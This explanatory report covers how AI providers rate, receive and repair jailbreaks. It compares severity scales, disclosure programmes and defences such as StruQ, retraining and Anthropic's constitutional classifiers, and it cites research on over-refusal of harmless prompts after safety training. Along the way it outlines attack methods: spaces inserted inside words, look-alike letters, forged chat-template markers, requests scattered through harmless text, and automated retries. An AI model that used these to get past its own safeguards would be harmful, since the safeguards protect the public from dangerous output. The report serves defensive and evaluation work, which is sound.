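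The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix will be available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unresolved ones.

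If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software disclosed in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model discovers the flaw that month, when no other tool can find it, and the jailbreak gets a higher rating. In a third, a present-day model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

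If Anthropic is right that many weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results, the finding that took Fable 5 off the market would also score CJS-0. Anthropic has therefore built its own main defence into the scale. It is still sensible to give a low score to help that attackers can get anywhere, since rushing to block it protects nobody. The weakness is in what counts as an existing tool. Suppose jailbreaks get the same exploit out of two companies' models, and each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool. Both findings would score zero, neither company would hurry to fix its model, and attackers could keep using both. A provider can avoid this by comparing only with tools that give the help without a jailbreak.

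### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It closely resembles the draft from Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* could not confirm that the company had helped to write it. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks.

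| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How soon it could cause harm | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Range for capability gain | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level help with severe potential consequences | About as capable in cyberattacks as the model without safeguards |
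| Capability gain of zero | Scoring ends at CJS-0 | Usual policies and ordinary security ratings apply |
| Final rating | None to Critical; assessors can only raise it | Low to critical; capability gain limits it in both directions |

The difference between the two definitions of the top score could matter for token manipulations. Under Anthropic's definition, assessors judge how useful the output is to an expert, while under the Forum's they compare it with what the same model can do when unrestrained. A garbled prompt that gets past the safeguards but also confuses the model may produce a reply that is worse than the unrestrained model's but still good enough to help an expert. That reply would score 4 on Anthropic's axis and less than 3 on the Forum's.

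### Scoring one token manipulation

In a hypothetical case, a researcher gets past a coding model's safeguards by adding spaces inside words. A program tries different spacings automatically and usually succeeds within 200 attempts. The technique works for finding vulnerabilities and for writing malware. The output is as good as the unprotected model's, and no existing tool can match it. A published paper describes the method.

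| Axis | Evidence | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, unavailable elsewhere | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Two unrelated kinds of cyber operation | High | 3 |
| Ease of use | Many attempts, but automatic and suitable for a novice | Low or high, depending on the reading | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Already published | Full marks | 3 |

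The finding gets the maximum of 12 points on the Forum's scale and a critical rating. On Anthropic's scale, it would probably be High or Critical, depending on how assessors score ease of weaponisation. Anthropic's June outline gave low scores to jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries, and this one needs the retries but not the skill. Assessors should score the human effort, or they will underrate Best-of-N attacks and similar methods, which are dangerous because a program can do the retrying.

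A provider also has to decide how to respond to each level. It could reasonably fix High and Critical findings urgently, fix Low and Medium ones routinely, and only record CJS-0 findings. Under that rule, the spacing attack would need an urgent fix.

If the triage team gives the same tasks to a widely available model in plain language and it does them equally well, capability gain falls to zero on both scales and the finding is only recorded. A routine fix would suit a finding in between. The output might be slightly better than existing tools can produce (a gain of 1), but cover only one vulnerability, need constant expert guidance, and require a search too expensive for most attackers. The other three scores would then be at or near zero, and the total would be close to the minimum.

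Token manipulations will often score high on the last three axes, because programs can apply many of them to any request and all four families are public. Many of the ratings will therefore depend on capability gain, which a jailbreak success rate doesn't measure. A red team has to measure it separately by running the same tasks on other models and on ordinary security software.

A CJS-0 finding is still worth keeping. A spacing attack that gets nothing special out of today's model might get something dangerous out of a more capable successor, particularly if both use the same tokeniser and similar safety training. The provider should therefore rescore its recorded attacks when it reruns them on a new model.

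Discoverability needs similar caution. A confidential finding scores 0 on Anthropic's axis, but that score could rise to the maximum as soon as someone leaks or rediscovers the technique. If the provider also calculates the rating as though the technique were public, it will know in advance which confidential findings are urgent.

### What scales built for cyber misuse leave out

Both scales rate the technique regardless of where a customer has deployed the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems. Kumari reports that Microsoft also wants incidents judged by their consequences, such as unauthorised access.

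CVSS scores describe how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that considers more of the circumstances. To avoid the same problem, a provider can search its own logs for a reported technique before setting the report's priority. A jailbreak rated Medium that 50 accounts are already using may be more urgent than one rated High that only its discoverer knows.

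Neither cyber scale counts how many companies' models a technique affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, that does:

*score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)*

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works. Fidelity is how fully the replies contain the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. A forged speaker marker that fits only one company's chat template might work on one vendor and two models, and would score 5.2 if the other values stayed the same. The formula doesn't include capability gain, so a jailbreak that produces only freely available information can score high. The score is useful mainly for deciding which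 other companies to warn.

The largest omission is the lack of coverage for subjects other than cyber. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes additions to 0DIN's method for chemical and biological threats, illegal drugs and other harms, but these measure how much prohibited content a reply contains, not how much it helps the user. Breadth may also be a misleading measure in biology, where a jailbreak that works for only one dangerous pathogen could be catastrophic. For some harms, capability gain is the wrong measure. A reply that encourages a suicidal user gives nobody a new capability, but it needs fixing whether or not other models give similar replies.

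### How outside findings reach providers

A provider can only triage the findings it receives. Competitions and paid bounties bring in some, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak outside these programmes may struggle to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have.

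Google argues that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark a reply as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint, but neither option has a place to describe the method or guarantees a response. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

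Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, separate from its form for security bugs. The company's paid *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is narrower and seeks universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that work reliably whatever the request. A character-level change that gets harmful answers to one request in six would fall outside that definition, though a provider should still want to hear about it.

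#### Legal risk and confidentiality

Looking for harmful output usually breaks a provider's terms of use. A safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith, often protects security researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the promises apply to.

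Under the confidentiality agreement for Anthropic's paid programme, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed. It isn't clear whether they may warn another company if the technique also works on its model. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows such warnings, and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension, since its programme for the most dangerous weapons remains closed.

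They also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

#### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to adopt four measures immediately:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected companies.
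- Developers should publish the criteria by which they grade severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should routinely share data on jailbreaks and the defences against them.

None of these four measures directly protects a researcher from a lawsuit or a closed account, so a provider that adopted them all would still need to extend its safe harbour to jailbreak testing.

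Companies have already begun sharing information. Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had set up a mechanism for this with its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose model did worst in FAR.AI's tests, was not a member.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. It would receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a deadline for repairs. Afterwards, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the companies provide, and release statistics on how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities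 released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process, but it depends on companies choosing to take part.

A clearing house would have made the Fable 5 dispute easier to resolve, because Anthropic and the government would have received the same independent assessment. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. That risk seems manageable, since the CERT centre already handles unpatched software flaws, but it is a good reason to delete working prompts once the affected companies confirm their fixes.

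A good form for reporting token-manipulation jailbreaks would accept the exact input as a file. A screenshot doesn't show which of several identical-looking characters the researcher typed, and email programs and web forms may remove repeated spaces or replace unusual characters. As a result, the provider could test an altered copy that no longer works and close a valid report. The form would also ask for the product, the model version and the number of attempts that failed before one worked.

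## Which changes make models more robust, and at what cost

After reproducing a jailbreak, a provider can repair the input handling, retrain the model or change the classifiers around it. If a user's text reaches the model as a real special token, that is a software bug, which engineers can fix once and check in every case, but a model that answers misspelt harmful requests has no single fault to correct. In the published experiments, training models to refuse such requests often made them refuse harmless ones too, and separate classifiers gave more protection with fewer false refusals.

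### Keeping typed text out of the reserved tokens

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined a filter with training to protect applications from prompt injection, where the user is honest but the outside material that the model reads may contain an attack. The application sends its instructions and the outside material separately to a program. The program deletes any text in the outside material that the tokeniser would convert into a reserved token, then uses reserved tokens to join the instructions and the material.

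The program repeats the deletion until it finds nothing left to delete. If it made only one pass, an attacker could hide one marker inside another, and removing the inner marker would join the two halves of the outer one. Tokenisers whose markers have no text form, such as Mistral's later tokenisers, don't need this step.

The filter also removes double hash signs, because Chen and colleagues found that they worked fairly well as imitation markers. Markdown, a common document format, uses the same signs for subheadings, so a provider that copied this rule would damage a lot of harmless text.

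No filter can list every imitation. The researchers therefore also trained two open models with 7 billion parameters to ignore instructions in the wrong place. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they planted an extra instruction in any outside material, sometimes after imitation markers and a fake reply, and the correct answer ignored it. The share of injections that succeeded changed as follows:

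| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Close imitations (worst case) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text refined by a second language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The models lost little general quality. A judge model rated the trained Llama's answers better than a reference model's 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% without the defence. For Mistral, the defence lowered this figure from 80.0% to 78.7%.

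OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, published some months later, applies the same idea to several levels of authority. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, got similar protection without changing the model's weights. They put five new special tokens at the start of the input and trained only the roughly 20,000 numbers that represent them. On their largest benchmark, hand-written injections succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four open models, about as rarely as with full retraining. In a separate test, optimised suffixes still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%. Developers can leave the tokens out when they trust the material and want the model's usual performance.

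Neither defence works well against an attacker who can optimise against it, and the adaptive attacks on StruQ by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case they tested. Jailbreaks expose a more basic gap, because users are entitled to give the model instructions. Even if the model could perfectly separate speakers, which would stop a user from forging its reply or a message from the developer, the user could still ask for something harmful in their own name, and the model would still have to refuse.

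When someone reports a special-token attack, the provider should first check the token sequence that reached the model. If it contains a real special token, the provider should fix the input software and can confirm the fix by testing every special token in every field. If it contains only an imitation in ordinary tokens, the provider should address the attack in the model's training, because a filter has no exact string to remove.

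### Cleaning up altered text

Normalisation converts altered text back to a standard form before a model or classifier reads it. Li and colleagues tried it on harmful requests whose altered versions had reversed the logit gap, their measure of whether a model leans towards refusing. Undoing digit-for-letter swaps restored the refusal signal for 60% to 100% of these requests, depending on the model, and undoing odd capitals restored it for 75% to 100%. When the alteration was spaces inside words, normalisation restored nothing on four of the five models. (In a few of these tests, no more than three requests qualified.)

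Inserted spaces are harder to remove because a fixed table of substitutions isn't enough. A program that rejoins words has to determine which spaces belong, which is difficult because "a part" and "apart" are both correct English.

Even simple substitutions damage harmless text. A rule that turns 1 into i changes vitamin B12 to "Bi2". Removing capitals breaks code in the many case-sensitive programming languages and makes the name Will look like a verb. Collapsing repeated spaces breaks Python code, which uses indentation to define program structure. Replacing look-alike letters with Latin ones is risky for people who write in other alphabets. It would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English "cop". Chinese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a rule that detects misplaced spaces in English doesn't work for them.

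A provider can avoid most of this damage by normalising only a copy of the text for the safeguard classifier and sending the original to the model. This leaves users' code and names intact but adds false alarms, which are easier to measure than the damage. If the classifier runs on both versions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts each time, it will wrongly flag at most 0.2% overall.

Re-tokenisation, which turns tokens back into text and splits it again to remove unusual segmentation, has much smaller drawbacks. It leaves every character in place, so it doesn't damage code, names or other languages, but it doesn't correct misspellings either. Systems that pass tokens between components should re-tokenise each message separately and then reapply the template, because converting a whole conversation to text may lose the template's real markers or turn a typed imitation into a real one.

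Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and goes by the majority of the replies. Li and colleagues tested it with ten copies, which means running the model about ten times per request. The attack success rate depends heavily on what they count. On Mistral-7B, it was 20% among the requests that the model refused in plain form and 58.5% across all 200 requests. The 58.5% can't be compared with the 35% for Mistral without a defence, because it treats every plain request that Mistral didn't refuse as a harmful answer, while the 35% counts only replies that a judge found harmful.

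Telling a model to analyse the request before replying takes fewer resources, but the results were inconsistent. On 50 altered requests, this instruction raised Mistral's refusal rate from 36% to 62% but lowered Llama's from 70% to 64%.

### Retraining on fragmented prompts

If fragmentation weakens refusals because safety training lacks fragmented prompts, the obvious fix is to add them to the training data. Li and colleagues tried this on five families of small open models. Their experiments cover 68 combinations of model, training method and settings, and include 55 trained checkpoints.

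The researchers compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a written refusal. In preference training, it gets a refusal and a harmful reply to the same request, and learns to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful reply. They also varied the number of examples, whether to mix in ordinary helpful conversations, and whether to fragment half of the harmful prompts. They altered the training prompts in the same ways as the prompts in the final attack, so the test should have favoured the training.

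The table shows results for 1,000 training examples, with helpful conversations and fragmented prompts included. An attack counted as successful if a judge found at least partly harmful help after up to 200 altered versions of a request.

| Model | Attack success before | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Harmless prompts refused before | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
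|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 6.0% | 35.5% | 7.2% | 66.8% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 11.2% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 32.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 66.8% | 5.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning stopped most attacks on Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals because most of their questions don't sound dangerous, but no provider could release a model that refuses so many safe questions.

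After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate on Mistral fell only from 35% to 30.5%, a change well within the disagreement between the judges Li and colleagues used. This is hard to reconcile with their counting Mistral as a third family in which fine-tuning removed the weakness. A narrower measure did improve on Mistral, the share of requests on which added spaces could reverse the logit gap.

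#### The paired test

That measure is one half of a paired test. The researchers start with 50 harmful requests, keep those that the model leans towards refusing, and let a program add spaces inside words to try to make the model lean towards complying. They do the same with 50 harmless prompts from XSTest. If training has taught the model to recognise harm in fragmented text, the program should succeed less often on the harmful requests and about as often as before on the harmless ones. If both rates fall, training has only made the model's refusals harder to reverse, whether or not the request is harmful.

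On Mistral, the rate fell from 94% to 22% for harmful requests and from 95.5% to 4% for harmless ones. The pattern was the same on Llama and Gemma. The effect came closest to being selective on Qwen-3-4B, where the rate fell from 79% to 55% for harmful requests and barely changed for harmless ones. However, the attack success rate on that model fell by only one percentage point.

A plain count of refused harmless prompts would have exposed the problem on Llama and Gemma too. The paired test is more useful for showing how the manipulation itself affects each kind of refusal. But its harmless half can rest on few prompts, because it uses only those the model leans towards refusing, and training changes which prompts those are. The researchers describe the test as a candidate that others still need to validate.

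#### Unstable results from preference training

Preference training didn't change how the models handled harmless prompts, but it didn't reliably stop attacks either. The most promising result was on Mistral, where attack success fell from 35% to 28%. Four repeat runs on a smaller dataset, differing only in random seed, gave rates of 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. A provider that trained only once could therefore have reported a much more robust model or a slightly worse one. On Llama, six runs with larger datasets gave rates between 35% and 42%, compared with 37% before training.

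Li and colleagues conclude that adding the missing fragmented prompts is necessary for a repair but not sufficient. Their Llama results give little evidence that it is necessary, because supervised fine-tuning on clean prompts alone produced much the same result as training with fragmented ones. After clean-only training, the model refused 67.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 66.8% after training with fragmented prompts, and both halves of the paired test fell by about 50 points. Most of the effect on Llama therefore seems to come from training on refusals of any kind.

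In an earlier pilot, by contrast, models trained on the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, refused only 8% to 17% of harmful prompts. The preferred reply is just the less harmful of two, and it often answers part of the question. A provider that reuses old safety data to fix a new jailbreak should first check whether the replies it trains on refuse harmful prompts.

These results come from one light training recipe, which used at most a few thousand examples and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Every prompt that the researchers deliberately fragmented was harmful and paired with a refusal. A provider could retrain all the weights on far more data and include fragmented harmless questions with helpful answers. The experiments are good evidence that a quick patch of this kind is a bad idea for small models,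 but weak evidence about full-scale safety training.

A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3, did better on the same tests. When it screened the prompts, the attack success rate fell from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than one percentage point. The classifier has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the models it protected, so it adds noticeably to the cost of running them.

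### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Providers can train classifiers for their own services and make them much cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers of each kind. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, applied known jailbreaks to them, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added many harmless conversations to the training data.

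One trained classifier screens prompts and another screens replies. The second scores the reply after every token, so it can stop the reply partway through without making the user wait for a complete answer.

#### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated total of 4,720 hours (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

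One reported jailbreak had seemed to succeed, but the classifier had flagged the reply. A bug in the surrounding software let users see up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Participants tried ciphers and other encodings, but the most successful reports relied mainly on rewording questions until they seemed harmless, or on getting very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. This is only weak evidence about token manipulations, because Sharma and colleagues don't give results for each technique.

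The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable in a product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but it wasn't tested in the bounty. Anthropic's two best-known results from 2025 therefore come from different systems, with the prototype resisting thousands of hours of attacks and the later version having a low rate of false refusals.

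#### What changed after further testing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that later testing exposed. Attackers could get past the prompt classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text and having the model reassemble them. They could also have the model replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Both tricks made the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply.

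Anthropic responded by having one classifier read the reply together with the prompt. This gave better protection but used 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for ways to run the classifier less often. The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
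|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last version is a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In an example in the paper, a small external classifier needs about 20,000 times as much computation per token. The saving from a two-stage design follows from a short calculation:

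*cost per exchange = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost*

If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier takes about a third of a unit. It sends about 10% of traffic to the second stage, so the two together take about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe takes almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of the compute needed with the small classifier, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

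The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. If jailbreaks were found at the same rate as in the oldest system, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions between rounds. The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. At 0.05%, the service would still refuse 500 of every million requests, some of them rightly.

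In about 1,700 hours of testing on the final version, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The previous version also held up in its bounty, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version with a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore good evidence that casual attackers will struggle, but little evidence that skilled ones will.

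The approach is promising against token manipulations mainly because a classifier that reads both the prompt and the reply can judge the reply even if the prompt is garbled. The probe might also recognise a fragmented request once the model has decoded it, though neither paper tests this separately. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token couldn't mark a whole exchange as harmful. This could also keep some users' typing errors from being flagged, but a provider would have to test harmless misspelt text to find out.

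### Learning from a few reported attacks

Sharma and colleagues expect testers to keep finding weaknesses, so they suggest adding a rapid response to new jailbreaks. They cite *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues that proposes mitigating jailbreaks with a few examples. A provider can take the first few attacks, have a model generate similar ones, and train a classifier on the results, rather than wait for a large collection. Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 after the Amazon report was similarly quick, but it led to more false alarms.

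More training examples won't help if the component lacks the information it needs. A classifier that sees only replies can't tell that "food flavouring" stands for a dangerous chemical when only the prompt explains the code, so Anthropic had to change what the classifier reads. A provider should therefore find out which component failed, and why, before generating training data.

### From a report to a regression test

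Suppose a researcher reports that adding spaces inside words gets a chat service to answer a harmful question. The provider first reproduces the attack by sending the exact input many times to the version in the report, along with the plain request for comparison. If the finding's severity justifies a repair, the logs from these runs help to locate the fault:

| What the logs show | Where to look first |
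|---|---|
| The plain request succeeds just as often | Refusal training or policy; the spaces aren't the cause |
| User text arrived as a real special token | Input handling |
| The classifier flags the plain prompt but passes the altered one | The classifier's training data, or a normalised copy of the prompt |
| The classifier flagged the reply but the user still received it | The software that delivers replies |
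| The model answers, but the service blocks every reply | Model training, with less urgency while the block holds |

The next step is to generate variants that cover new requests, other positions for the spaces and other kinds of alteration. Some variants will be useless because the alteration destroys the request's meaning. Sharma and colleagues filtered these out by giving the plain and altered versions to a model without refusal training and checking that the answers overlapped. They warn that training on poor attack examples can make a classifier worse.

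Providers have to keep some variants out of training, including whole techniques as well as new examples of the reported one. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques they hadn't applied to the training data. Their reply classifier did better on these attacks than on familiar ones, possibly because the unusual jailbreaks confused the model and made its replies look suspicious.

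After the fix, the provider tests all of these groups, plus harmless requests with the same alterations. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt, answered | 12 of 50 attempts | 0 of 50 |
| New harmful requests with added spaces, answered | 48 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Harmful requests with look-alike letters (not in training), answered | 40 of 200 | 36 of 200 |
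| Harmless requests with added spaces, refused | 6 of 200 | 58 of 200 |

A provider that retested only the reported prompt would see just the first row and conclude that the problem was fixed. The second row shows that the fix also works on new requests. But the fix has hardly affected attacks that use look-alike letters, and the service now refuses 29% of harmless requests with stray spaces, up from 3%. The engineers would have good reason to add harmless fragmented text to the training data and retrain the model.

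The reported prompt is a particularly poor test of a fix because it's the one input the engineers are sure to have seen. A rule that blocks its exact wording would pass, and so would a model that had memorised it. Real fixes have failed on other inputs. In early experiments at Anthropic, the robustness a model gained from training on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. AISI's testers found new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after each round of fixes.

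Once the fix passes, the provider turns the reported prompt and a sample of its variants into a regression test and runs it on every later version. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests because a new system can look better overall but have become much weaker against one kind of attack. For example, average success across ten attack families could fall from 5% to 3% while success with added spaces rises from 2% to 12%. This is a real risk with retraining, because Mistral's results varied so much with the random seed alone.

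The regression test should run on the complete service as well as on the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks. One such bug let users read 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed it. They also warn that engineers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit the system to a limited set of cases. A provider therefore needs to have people regularly attack the repaired system, and to add whatever they find to the regression tests.
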